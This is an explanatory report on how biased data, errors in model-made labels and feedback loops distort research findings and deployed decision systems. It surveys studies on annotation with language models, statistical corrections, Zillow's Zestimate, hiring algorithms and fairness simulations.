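The evidence so far gives little reason to assume that professionals are harder to mislead than the students and paid online workers who made up most of the participants in experiments on biased advice. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment on responses to mental health emergencies in which biased recommendations strongly influenced both experts and non-experts, although people who received no recommendations made unbiased decisions.

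## How does bias enter research that relies on model outputs?

Researchers who analyse data that a model has influenced or labelled are another stage of the pipeline. They choose the data, the model and the prompt, interpret the results and decide what to study next. Any of these steps can add bias, and a published finding can affect what data other people collect.

### Behaviour that platforms have already shaped

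Some data are biased before a researcher obtains them. Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Its developers chose search terms whose frequency matched past figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Between August 2011 and September 2013, the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and at one point they were more than double the CDC's figures.

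Google's changes to its search engine probably contributed to its flu model's errors. Google announced in June 2011 that it had started suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both features could lead people with a cold to search for flu, and the model would count those searches as signs of flu. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors. Outsiders could not confirm this explanation because Google never published its full list of search terms.

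A simple forecast based on CDC figures several weeks old had an average error of 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the search data still contained useful information.

Wagner, Strohmaier and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring algorithmically infused societies*, describe data on behaviour that algorithms influence as "collected under the algorithm". One of their examples is homophily, the tendency of people to befriend others like themselves. Sociologists developed the idea by studying settings such as schools, where pupils chose their own friends. On a social network, software suggests friends, and its designers may have relied on theories of homophily. If so, and if users accept its suggestions of similar people, the network's data will appear to confirm the theory that helped produce them.

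Moderation software can also distort comparisons. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 posts are abusive in each of two languages, and a platform's filter removes 40 of the abusive posts in the first language but only 20 in the second. A researcher who collects the remaining posts will find abuse in 10 of 960 (1.0%) and 30 of 980 (3.1%). Abuse will seem about three times as common in the second language, although it was equally common in both before filtering.

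### Why labelling errors can bias a finding

Researchers also create bias when they use a model to label their data. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a new antibiotic causes more rashes than an older one. The answer is in doctors' notes, which the researcher has a language model read because specialists would take too long.

Suppose there are 10,000 notes for each drug, and 20% of patients on the new drug and 10% on the old one had a rash. One model mislabels 15% of all notes at random. Another misses half of the rashes among patients on the new drug, perhaps because doctors describe them in unfamiliar words, but labels all other notes correctly.

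| Labels | Rashes, new drug | Rashes, old drug | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 100% |
| Random errors | 29% | 22% | 7 points | 85% |
| Missed rashes, new drug only | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 95% |

The more accurate model hides the drug's effect completely. The reason is that:

estimated difference = true difference + (average error for new drug − average error for old drug)

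With random errors, this is 10 + (9 − 12) = 7 points. With the second model, it is 10 + (−10 − 0) = 0. A regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one or more other factors, has the same problem. Labelling errors bias its results when their average size depends on those factors.

Yang and Wang simulated a similar study with 10,000 patients, in which the new drug multiplied the odds of an adverse event by 2.7. When the labels were 85% accurate and their errors were random, the estimate was about 1.9. Two other sets of labels were about 94% accurate. One mostly missed events among patients on the new drug and gave an estimate of 1.4, while the other mostly missed events among the remaining patients and gave 4.2.

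### Thirteen million labels

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They use "hacking" as in "p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result, but they also include good-faith mistakes. Of 93 papers they reviewed on labelling with language models, 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, and more than half of those did not discuss checking the model's labels.

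The team collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party's manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 language models label the texts, with five to seven prompts for each task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on the original labels, which mostly came from people, and others on the models' labels. They counted a conclusion from a model's labels as wrong if it did not match the result from the original labels on whether there was a significant difference, or on its direction.

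| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

GPT-4o's labels led to false positives for 26.3% of hypotheses without a real difference, and to missed or reversed effects for 36.0% of hypotheses with one. Weighting the two groups equally gives an overall risk of about 31%, compared with about 50% for the smallest models. But the smallest Llama model produced no more false positives than GPT-4o. The larger models did better because they missed and reversed fewer real effects.

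Even when a model found a real effect in the right direction, it often got the size wrong, with an average error of 41% to 77% depending on the model.

A dishonest researcher could introduce much more error by choosing the combination of model and prompt that gave the result they wanted. Each task had at least 90 combinations. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the original labels, at least one combination produced a significant difference. For 98.1% of the real effects, at least one combination hid the effect, and for 68.3%, at least one reversed it. With only the seven best models, false positives were still possible for 69.7% of hypotheses. A reader who sees only the published combination cannot tell how many others the researcher tried.

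Results close to the significance threshold were the least reliable. When the original labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the models' labels gave a significant difference almost 70% of the time. High accuracy made wrong conclusions less common but didn't prevent them. In one task, a model scored 93% on F1, a common measure of labelling accuracy, and still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

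The risk of a wrong conclusion could be higher or lower in real studies. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which human labellers disagreed, so the remaining texts may have been easier to label than usual. About half of the hypotheses compared texts that contained a certain keyword with texts that did not, and researchers might not have chosen those comparisons. The method also counts a change in the p-value from 0.049 to 0.051 as a wrong conclusion, although the evidence is almost the same. Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the original results.

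### Do newer models still disagree?

The models in that study date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Yang and Wang reanalysed two published studies with eight downloadable models, some of them released later in 2025. One of the studies was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 American pupils. Human graders' scores showed that the pupils' essays improved by 0.44 on a standard scale. Scores from all eight models also showed an improvement, but a smaller one, between 0.19 and 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders' did not give the estimate closest to 0.44.

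The other study examined economic news on Russian state television. Based on human labels, reports were more likely to link Russian officials to good news than bad. Labels from some of the eight models showed the same pattern, but labels from two showed the opposite.

Studies with newer models have found similar problems. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) used models from seven companies to score the same earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. For some of the qualities it measured, the choice of model changed the size, direction or significance of the relationship between the scores and share returns. Results for other qualities were more consistent.

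*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reanalysed three political science studies using language models, including GPT-5.5-mini. In one study, replacing human labels with a language model's reversed the direction of an effect. In the other two, labels from the best language models gave results close to those from human labels, while labels from other models overstated them. Newer models can give the right answer, but researchers cannot tell in advance which model will for their question.

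Labelling is still difficult for recent models. On one task in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 matched 60% of the reference labels and GLM-5.3 matched 63%.

Errors can cancel in a total, as in the clinic example. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small, older models label 500 tweets, 215 of which were hate speech. One model, Zephyr, also counted 215, but only because it missed 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 others. Another, Mistral, labelled 75% of the tweets as hate speech, when the true share was 43%. A researcher who switched from Zephyr to Mistral halfway through a project would see a large rise in hate speech that had not happened. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) warn in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that companies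 may change their online models without notice, so a change of model could also happen without the researcher's knowledge.

Running the same analysis with several models shows whether a result depends on the model, but cannot reveal an error they all share. All eight models understated the effect of the reading programme. Kotte's three models classified 28% to 44% of a set of tweets as opposing abortion, when the true share was 67.5%.

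### Correcting a model's labels with a human sample

Researchers can correct for a model's errors if people label a random sample of the same texts. One method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses the sample to estimate the model's average error and then removes that error from the full result:

corrected average = model's average for all texts + sample average of (human label − model label)

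Suppose specialists read 100 random notes for each drug in the earlier example. For the new drug, they find 21 rashes and the model finds 11 of them. For the old drug, the specialists and the model find the same 9.

New drug: 10% + (21% − 11%) = 20%
Old drug: 10% + (9% − 9%) = 10%

The correction recovers the 10-point difference that the model's bias had hidden. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that this bias cancels out because the model's average label is expected to be the same in the random sample as in the other texts.

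The corrected result is also more precise than the 200 human labels alone, with a margin of error of about 6 points compared with about 10. If specialists had read all 20,000 notes, the margin would be about 1 point. They would then almost certainly detect a true difference of 3 points, which the corrected analysis would usually miss.

A more general version, set out in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), multiplies the model's labels by a weight, λ:

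corrected average = λ × model's average for the unlabelled texts + sample average of (human label − λ × model label)

With λ = 0, the researcher ignores the model and uses only the human labels. A suitable λ makes the result at least as precise as the human labels alone would. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in human labels that the model explains. With an R² of 0.5, about 500 human labels would give about the same precision as 1,000 without the model, while uninformative model labels would not reduce the number needed.

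Design-based supervised learning, developed by Egami and colleagues, corrects the individual labels, which researchers can then use in an ordinary regression. In its simplest form, each text that a person has checked gets this label:

adjusted label = model label + (human label − model label) / chance of selection

Texts that the specialists don't check keep the model's label. In the example, each note had a 1% chance of selection. If the specialists find a rash that the model missed, the adjusted label is 0 + 1/0.01 = 100, because that note represents about 100 like it. Ten such notes add 1,000 rashes to the 1,000 that the model found, which gives the correct total of 2,000. Researchers can check some kinds of text more often than others, as long as they know each text's chance of selection and that chance is never zero.

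Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so any bias that the labellers share remains in the corrected result. Fang and colleagues also advise researchers to keep the human-labelled texts they use to check the model separate from those they use to write the prompt. Otherwise the model will seem more accurate than it is.

### What the corrections cost

Baumann and colleagues tested several corrections on their 37 tasks. When they replaced some of a model's labels with human ones, false positives remained at 30% or more. Confidence-driven inference, in which people check the texts the model is most likely to have mislabelled, reduced them to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections increased the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mix of human and model labels.

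With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. This result may not apply to larger projects, because the datasets had at most 10,000 texts. In some cases the human labels covered more than half of them, so model outputs could add little. A correction is more useful to a researcher with millions of unlabelled texts.

In the three political science studies, design-based supervised learning removed the bias every time, even with the worst model labels. As in the example of the two drugs, the results were less certain when the human sample was small. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, finds that such regressions can improve if the model outputs a probability for each label instead of a single answer. For a note that may describe a rash, a probability of 45% gives more information than a plain "no".

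Researchers must also decide whether a false positive or a missed effect would be worse. For researchers claiming a new discovery, Baumann and colleagues recommend using human labels alone or a correction that limits false positives. When missing a real effect would be worse, they suggest combining human and model labels without a correction. They also recommend choosing models and prompts before seeing any results and reporting every combination tried.

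### From one study to the next

A wrong finding can affect the data for later studies. Suppose researchers publish the false result that the new antibiotic causes no more rashes than the old one. Doctors may then check patients less carefully for rashes, and later notes will mention fewer of them. Even a perfect model would find too few rashes in those notes. This feedback is plausible, but the experiments on labelling have not tested it, since they do not follow a finding's effect on later data.

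Repeating the study may not correct the bias if every team uses the same model. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) suggests that AI-assisted research makes errors more alike across studies, while the larger number of studies reduces random noise. If ten teams each used the model that missed half of the new drug's rashes, all ten would find little or no difference, and averaging their results would not remove the error. Ten teams with their own human labellers could share some biases too, but mistakes specific to one team would partly cancel out.

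Researchers' choice of subject can also be part of a feedback loop. *Social Data* warns that researchers often study whatever the easily available data and tools allow. If the resulting papers encourage people to gather more data on the same subjects, the gap in data between those subjects and others will grow.

### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. A language model identified 310,957 of them, or 0.75%, as using AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations.

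To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For each batch of papers, they measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were working on the same problem without building on each other's results.

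AI papers were concentrated in areas with plenty of data. A topic's funding and earlier impact were almost unrelated to how much AI its researchers used.

The 4.63% is a difference between two sets of papers, and does not mean that science now covers 4.63% fewer topics. AI papers could cluster around a few subjects while other scientists continue to study everything else. The overall range would shrink only if AI research replaced work on other topics. The study also cannot establish that AI caused the difference, and most of its data come from before large language models became widespread.

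Research on a narrow range of topics is not necessarily biased. Scientists can measure each topic accurately, and overlapping studies can help them find mistakes. Bias would arise if people treated the well-studied topics as representative of the rest, for example by applying results from patients with detailed medical records to patients with sparse ones. Hao and colleagues did not measure such errors or test whether AI papers lead to more data on the same topics.

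AI can also draw attention to neglected subjects. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, gave researchers predictions for proteins whose structure had been unknown. Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026) finds that after AlphaFold's release, basic research on these proteins grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins with a known structure. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also finds that research using AI tends to be more novel, although this depends on how scientists use it.

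The evidence on AI systems that propose research ideas is less encouraging. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas with five language models and five systems for running them as research agents. The ideas were more alike than human papers in the same area, and they were closer to the papers the agents started from than later human work was.

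More capable AI may narrow research less. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes mathematical models by Gans in which weaker AI makes familiar research cheaper, so scientists do more of it, and only sufficiently capable AI leads them to more novel questions. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) suggests that future systems could counteract the narrowing by varying their assumptions and methods.

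## When does a loop enlarge bias, when does it shrink it, and how can one tell?

Whether a bias fades, levels off or keeps growing depends on how much of it each round passes on to the next. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows the possibilities:

next bias = gain × current bias + new bias added each round

The gain is the factor by which one round of the loop multiplies the bias it receives. Suppose a pipeline starts with no bias, and faults in its sampling, labelling and training add 2 percentage points of bias each round.

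| Gain | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 points | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2 points | 5.4 | 13.0 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 points | 6.0 | 20.0 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 2 points | 6.6 | 31.9 | No limit |

If the gain is between 0 and 1, the bias levels off at the bias added each round divided by (1 − gain). If the faults add 2 points each round and the gain is 0.9, the bias levels off at 2 / 0.1 = 20 points, ten times that amount. With a gain of 1.1, each increase is larger than the last, and the bias grows without limit.

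The gain also determines how long a bias persists after someone repairs its source. If no new bias enters, a gain of 0.5 halves the remaining bias every round, while a gain of 0.9 takes seven rounds to halve it. With a gain of 1 the bias stays the same size, and with a gain of 1.1 it keeps growing.

Several loops fit this model. For the lender whose interest rates affected repayment, the gain was 0.3 and each round added 6 points, so the gap levelled off at 6 / 0.7 = 8.6 points above its original size. The 10-point ceiling for a model that supplied 80% of its own training labels corresponds to a gain of 0.8. In the urn model of policing with equal crime, the gain was 1 on average, so a chance imbalance did not tend to shrink.

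### What determines the gain

A loop's gain is the product of the gains of its links. Suppose decisions reflect 80% of an error in the predictions, half of that reaches the new records, and the next model copies the records exactly. The gain is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4. One link can be weak enough to keep the loop stable or strong enough to make it unstable. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with sad faces, the network multiplied the bias in its labels by about five. People who saw its answers picked up only about 40% of the network's bias, but this was enough to double the original bias.

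A real loop's gain also changes over time. Runaway growth must eventually stop, for example when one area already gets every patrol. Pagan and colleagues therefore ask whether a loop settles, and whether the state it settles in is acceptable. They find these questions more useful than the labels "positive" and "negative". Engineers use those labels for loops that reinforce or dampen a change, but other people often use them for good and bad results.

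Their simulated video platform shows that a loop can either shrink or enlarge bias. In one version, the system initially recorded one group's interest in a video as 0.2 too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Users' later clicks reflected their interest accurately, so the bias had almost vanished after 50,000 steps. In another version, the first model was unbiased, but a recommendation made users 20% more likely to click and the lack of one made them 20% less likely. The clicks therefore partly reflected the model's own recommendations, and a model retrained on them overestimated the keener group's interest by about 0.2 and underestimated the other group's by the same amount.

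### When discrimination makes a group look better

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that a model trained on the results of biased decisions can reverse the bias instead of repeating it.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a job with identical CVs. Managers interview them all, but the data don't include the interviews. Managers can tell from the interviews that, in each group, 20 people have a 90% chance of doing the job well, 30 have a 70% chance, and 50 have a 40% chance. They hire everyone from A with at least a 70% chance, but only those from B with a 90% chance. They therefore hire 50 people from A, of whom 39 do well, and 20 from B, of whom 18 do well.

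A model trained on these employees' performance, with only their CVs and groups as inputs, will predict a 78% chance of success for A and 90% for B. The true success rate among all applicants is 59% in both groups. Rambachan and Roth use the term "bias reversal" for this effect, in which the model favours a group more as managers discriminate against it more. The model's prediction is less accurate for B than for A, but the error helps B's applicants.

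The same argument applies to police searches. If officers search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion, a smaller share of those searches will find anything illegal. A model trained on the results will then rate Black pedestrians as less risky than it would if officers were unbiased.

Reversal depends on what the model learns to predict, as the hiring example shows.

| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B | Group favoured |
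|---|---|---|---|
| Good performance, among people hired | 39 / 50 = 78% | 18 / 20 = 90% | B |
| Being hired | 50 / 100 = 50% | 20 / 100 = 20% | A |
| Being hired and performing well, with everyone else counted as a failure | 39 / 100 = 39% | 18 / 100 = 18% | A |

Rambachan and Roth note that the last two choices are common. Developers of hiring software often train it on managers' past decisions, and some medical models treat a missing outcome as a negative one.

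Reversal can also fail for other reasons:

- The managers may know nothing beyond what is in the data. If they judged only the CV, a higher bar would not make B's employees look better than A's employees with the same CV.
- The label may itself be biased, for example because managers underrate B's employees after hiring them.
- The model may not know the group. In the example, it would then predict 57 / 70 = 81% for everyone. If other features reveal the group, reversal can still occur, so removing race from a model can sometimes take away an advantage for the group it was meant to protect.
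- The discrimination may take another form. The proof covers decision-makers who set a different bar for one group, and stereotypes or less accurate judgements of that group could have different effects.

Rambachan and Roth tested the theory with data on more than 350,000 police searches in New York from 2008 to 2013. They created more and less biased versions of the data by deleting searches according to the person's race and the estimated chance of finding something. They also hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model. As the searches became more biased against Black people, a model trained on what the searches found placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models trained to predict who would be searched placed more there. The search results were real, but the researchers had added the bias, so the test does not show how often reversal happens in practice.

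Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that a model can remove the bias in past human decisions only if those decisions were noisy, or inconsistent, enough. A manager who sometimes hires people from a group he usually rejects provides evidence about them that a perfectly consistent manager would not. Without enough of this noise, the model copies the bias or makes it worse.

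These results concern one pass through the pipeline, and a reversal may disappear on the next. Suppose the firm in the example drops its interviews and hires from whichever group the model rates higher. It hires from B, but only 59% of the new employees do well, so retraining the model on their results lowers its prediction for B. The model then rates A higher, and the firm hires from A. Those employees also succeed 59% of the time, and the two predictions become equal. The loop corrects these errors because the firm hires the people it has overestimated and sees how they perform. If the model had underestimated B, the firm would have hired nobody from B and found no evidence of the mistake.

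### Why a single fairness test can miss a loop

A test soon after release may come too early to show whether bias will level off or keep growing. In the table of gains, the bias is 2 points after one round both when it eventually stops at 4 and when it grows without limit. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction, notes that a loop's effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time. A single test can also rank systems wrongly. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, PredPol was fairer than hot spots policing on average, but its bias grew faster.

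A model can also pass a fairness test because of a rule that later widens the gap between groups. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank that approves equal shares of two groups, although one has lower credit scores on average. If more borrowers in that group default, their scores fall. Applicants the bank refuses may apply elsewhere, and the extra credit checks lower their scores too. After a few years the approval rates may differ, even if the bank has changed nothing.

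Waiting longer does not help if the loop also distorts the test data. Zillow, an American property website, publishes an automated estimate of each home's value, called the Zestimate. In *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, Malik and Manzoor (2023) estimate that raising a home's Zestimate by $10,000 raises its expected sale price by $1,500. If a home would sell for $300,000 with an accurate Zestimate, but its Zestimate is $340,000, that estimate implies an expected sale price of $306,000. Checked against that price, the Zestimate appears to be off by $34,000 instead of $40,000.

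| How far the sale price follows the estimate | Sale price | Recorded error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $300,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 15% | $306,000 | $34,000 | $40,000 |
| 50% | $320,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 100% | $340,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

The more people rely on the estimate, the more accurate it appears. In Malik and Manzoor's theoretical model, this apparent accuracy leads the website to report more confidence, which makes people rely on the estimate even more. Errors in the estimates for individual homes fade because sellers have other information, but overconfidence and reliance reinforce each other. In the extreme case, estimates match sale prices perfectly, but both are unrelated to what buyers would otherwise have paid. The housing data support the model's assumptions but do not show that the market has reached this extreme.

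Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, reach a similar but more general result. They treat each round as a function that turns one distribution of data into the next, and derive conditions under which the model's errors either shrink towards zero or spread out without limit. Errors shrink towards zero when a loop confirms its own predictions. A falling error rate can therefore mean either that the model is learning about the world or that the data are coming to match its predictions.

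### Measuring a loop in use

To find out what a loop has done, an organisation needs to know which records its model influenced. Each record could include the model version, the prediction that staff or customers saw, the decision that followed and whether anyone overruled the model. This information is hard to reconstruct later. Zillow's pages, for example, show a graph of past Zestimates, but the values are not necessarily the ones buyers and sellers saw at the time. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, therefore used data collected from the live pages about every two weeks.

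A random sample outside the model's influence gives a more direct measurement. The lender whose interest rates affected repayment could offer identical terms to some randomly chosen applicants, whatever the model predicted. The repayment gap would be about 20 points among those loans, compared with 28.6 points in the ordinary records, and the loop would account for the difference. A sample of 1,000 such loans in each group would be large enough to detect this loop, because the gap's margin of error would be about 4 points, but 100 in each group would be too few, with a margin of about 14 points.

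Even a random sample can miss part of the effect. It will not include people who have stopped applying, and a borrower made poorer by an earlier expensive loan will still be poorer when given fair terms.

Comparing rounds can show whether a bias is growing. Dividing the latest increase by the one before gives a rough estimate of the gain. If a gap goes from 2 to 4.2 to 6.6 points, the estimate is 2.4 / 2.2, or about 1.1. But the measurements must be precise. In this example, gains of 0.9 and 1.1 would produce gaps only 1.2 points apart after three rounds, well within the margin of error of a sample of 1,000 loans per group.

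Changes between rounds can also have outside causes, such as a recession. Many organisations use drift detectors, programs that raise an alarm when data or errors change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested two common detectors on simulated loops. The one that checks for rising errors missed the loop in every test, because a loop does not always increase errors and can even reduce them. The one that checks for changes in the data detected all but the weakest loops when it ran alongside a model that caused them, but it could not distinguish a loop from an outside change.

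Gower-Winter and colleagues propose an experiment, CheckerBoard, to test whether a model's predictions change the cases it later receives. The experiment divides cases into two groups by the value of a feature. It predicts "yes" for one group and "no" for the other, regardless of the truth, then swaps the predictions after a set number of cases. If each group becomes more common whenever it receives a particular prediction, the prediction is probably the cause. For instance, approving one type of loan application might attract more applications like it.

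When researchers added loops to data on loans and water quality, the method detected all but the weakest almost perfectly. It failed on credit card data, where only 0.172% of the cases were fraudulent. In tests without a loop, it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs. It also requires deliberately wrong predictions, which would be unacceptable in a hospital and costly for a bank.

Detection also works best early. Once a loop has settled, the data stop changing, so neither a drift detector nor a comparison of rounds will reveal bias. A random sample still can reveal it, because it measures the effect of the model's decisions rather than the change from one round to the next.

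### Simulating a system before release

Developers can look for loops before a system affects anyone. With FairSense, a tool that She and colleagues built, a developer specifies the system's design options, assumptions about how people and surroundings will respond, and a measure of unfairness. The tool then simulates many rounds for different combinations of options and assumptions. Because chance affects each run, it repeats a combination until the average result is stable. Finally, a regression estimates which choices and assumptions contribute most to long-term unfairness.

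She and colleagues tried FairSense on three systems, each with a different unfairness score. For lending, the score is the gap in approval rates between Black and White applicants. For opioid prescriptions, it is the gap between men's and women's average predicted risk of addiction. For policing, it is how much the software's over-policing varies across districts.

| System | Combinations simulated | Average change in unfairness | Most influential factor | Share of variation it explains |
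|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 | Up by 3.2 points | Lending rule | 77% |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | From 0.25% to 2.86% | Type of model | 97% |
| Predictive policing | 105 | From 0.74% to 21.5% | Share of crimes discovered outside hotspots | 69% |

In each case, one factor mattered far more than the others, so a developer would know what to study first. In policing, that factor was an assumption about the world rather than a design choice, so a police force could learn more by measuring how many crimes it misses outside hotspots than by adjusting the software.

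In the lending case, a rule that maximised the bank's profit increased unfairness less than one that equalised opportunity between the groups. This agrees with earlier theoretical work by Liu and colleagues, who found that a rule designed to be fair in the short term can harm a group later if more of its members default. But She and colleagues' score subtracts the initial unfairness, so a rule that starts with a large gap and keeps it can score better than one that starts with almost no gap and develops a small one.

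Simulating every combination of settings took 2.3 hours for lending and almost 119 hours for policing. Simulating only a sample of combinations that included every pair of settings at least once took six minutes for lending and about 40 hours for policing, and produced nearly the same ranking of factors.

Yining She and colleagues did not test whether FairSense predicts what happens in real systems. They argue that nobody has the data for such a test, and that collecting it would mean releasing many versions of a system, including harmful ones. Instead, they compared their results for lending and policing with earlier analyses, which agreed. The agreement is weak support, because the earlier work was also theoretical or simulated and made some of the same assumptions.

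### Simulation and the field

Much of the evidence on complete loops is limited because it comes from simulations. These produced the results on runaway patrols, corrupted intensive care records and converging recommendations, even when the researchers started with real data. Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no real dataset with a confirmed loop on which to test their detector. Field studies more often measure a single link in a loop, as Jabri did when she estimated how PredPol's boxes changed crime and arrests.

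Fu and colleagues explain that field evidence is scarce because a researcher needs something that changes the predictions for reasons unrelated to the outcome, and must then trace its effects through people's decisions and back into the model. Zillow made such changes when it updated its algorithm in April, June and October 2019. The updates suddenly altered the Zestimates of most homes, although the homes had not changed.

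Using data from Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, Fu and colleagues found that a 1% increase in a home's Zestimate before it went on sale raised the asking price by 0.733%. Once the home was on the market, a 1% increase raised the final price by 0.081% if the asking price stayed the same. Zillow then used asking and sale prices to update the Zestimates of that home and similar ones, so earlier Zestimates influenced later ones.

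Both effects are below 1, so an error should shrink as it passes through the loop. Fu and colleagues checked this by simulating 10,000 similar homes and raising their Zestimates by an average of 20%. Prices rose at first, then returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks. Averaging across similar homes also helped, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

They then looked for the same pattern in real prices. When the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020, homes already on the market sold for unexpectedly high prices in some postcode areas and unexpectedly low prices in others. If the loop had sustained these differences, the gap between the two groups of areas would have persisted or widened, but it disappeared within a few months. This is good evidence against runaway growth in that market, but it does not measure the gain, because temporary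 price differences would also have faded without a loop.

The result also covers only a single shock, but many pipelines add new bias every round. If Zillow's model consistently undervalued homes in one type of neighbourhood, averaging across similar homes would not cancel the errors. Even with a gain below 1, that bias would level off instead of disappearing.

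## Which changes to data collection and training weaken the loop?

Errors in Zillow's estimates could fade partly because a home with a wrong estimate still sold, which produced a price. But when a lender or employer rejects an applicant, there is no record of how that applicant would have done. The most direct remedy is therefore to obtain outcomes for some of the cases the model would reject. Researchers call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means always choosing what looks best on current evidence.

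### Interviewing people the model knows little about

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested the idea on the records of a large American company. The company received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, and about 90% of interviews did not lead to a hire.

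Li and colleagues compared two algorithms for choosing whom to interview. Both learned from the interviews of 2016 and 2017, and both predicted each later applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed. One simply picked the applicants with the highest predictions. The other, an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

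The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose education, experience and other features are rare in the training data. Suppose the model predicts 12% for a familiar kind of applicant, with an uncertainty of 2 points, and 9% for an unfamiliar kind, with an uncertainty of 5 points. Their scores are 15.9% and 18.8%, so the unfamiliar applicant gets the interview. If further interviews confirm the 9% and reduce the uncertainty to 1 point, the score falls to 11.0% and the algorithm goes back to choosing the familiar kind. A group therefore keeps its extra interviews only if its members do well in them.

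From January 2018, both algorithms updated their training data after every 100 applicants. Each chose as many people as the recruiters had.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Share hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Algorithm without the bonus | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Algorithm with the bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

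Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of the applicants. The algorithm without the bonus selected few of them, even though it kept retraining, because it could learn only about people it had chosen. The algorithm with the exploration bonus produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than that one, but still far more than the recruiters' choices did. It also found better candidates than an ordinary algorithm with a quota for each group. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm, it still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

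Neither algorithm actually chose applicants, so Li and colleagues had to estimate how applicants the company never interviewed would have done, based on similar people it did interview. These estimates would be too high if recruiters had screened out weak candidates for reasons missing from the data. To check, the researchers compared stricter and more lenient recruiters, to whom the company had assigned applicants at random. If recruiters could spot weaknesses that were missing from the data, the applicants chosen by stricter recruiters should have done better in interviews, but they did not.

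The archive also slowed the algorithms' learning. If the exploring algorithm selected 50 theatre graduates for interview but the company had interviewed only five, the algorithm could learn from only those five. Its estimates would stay uncertain for longer and it would keep favouring theatre graduates, so a live version might select fewer unfamiliar applicants than the table suggests.

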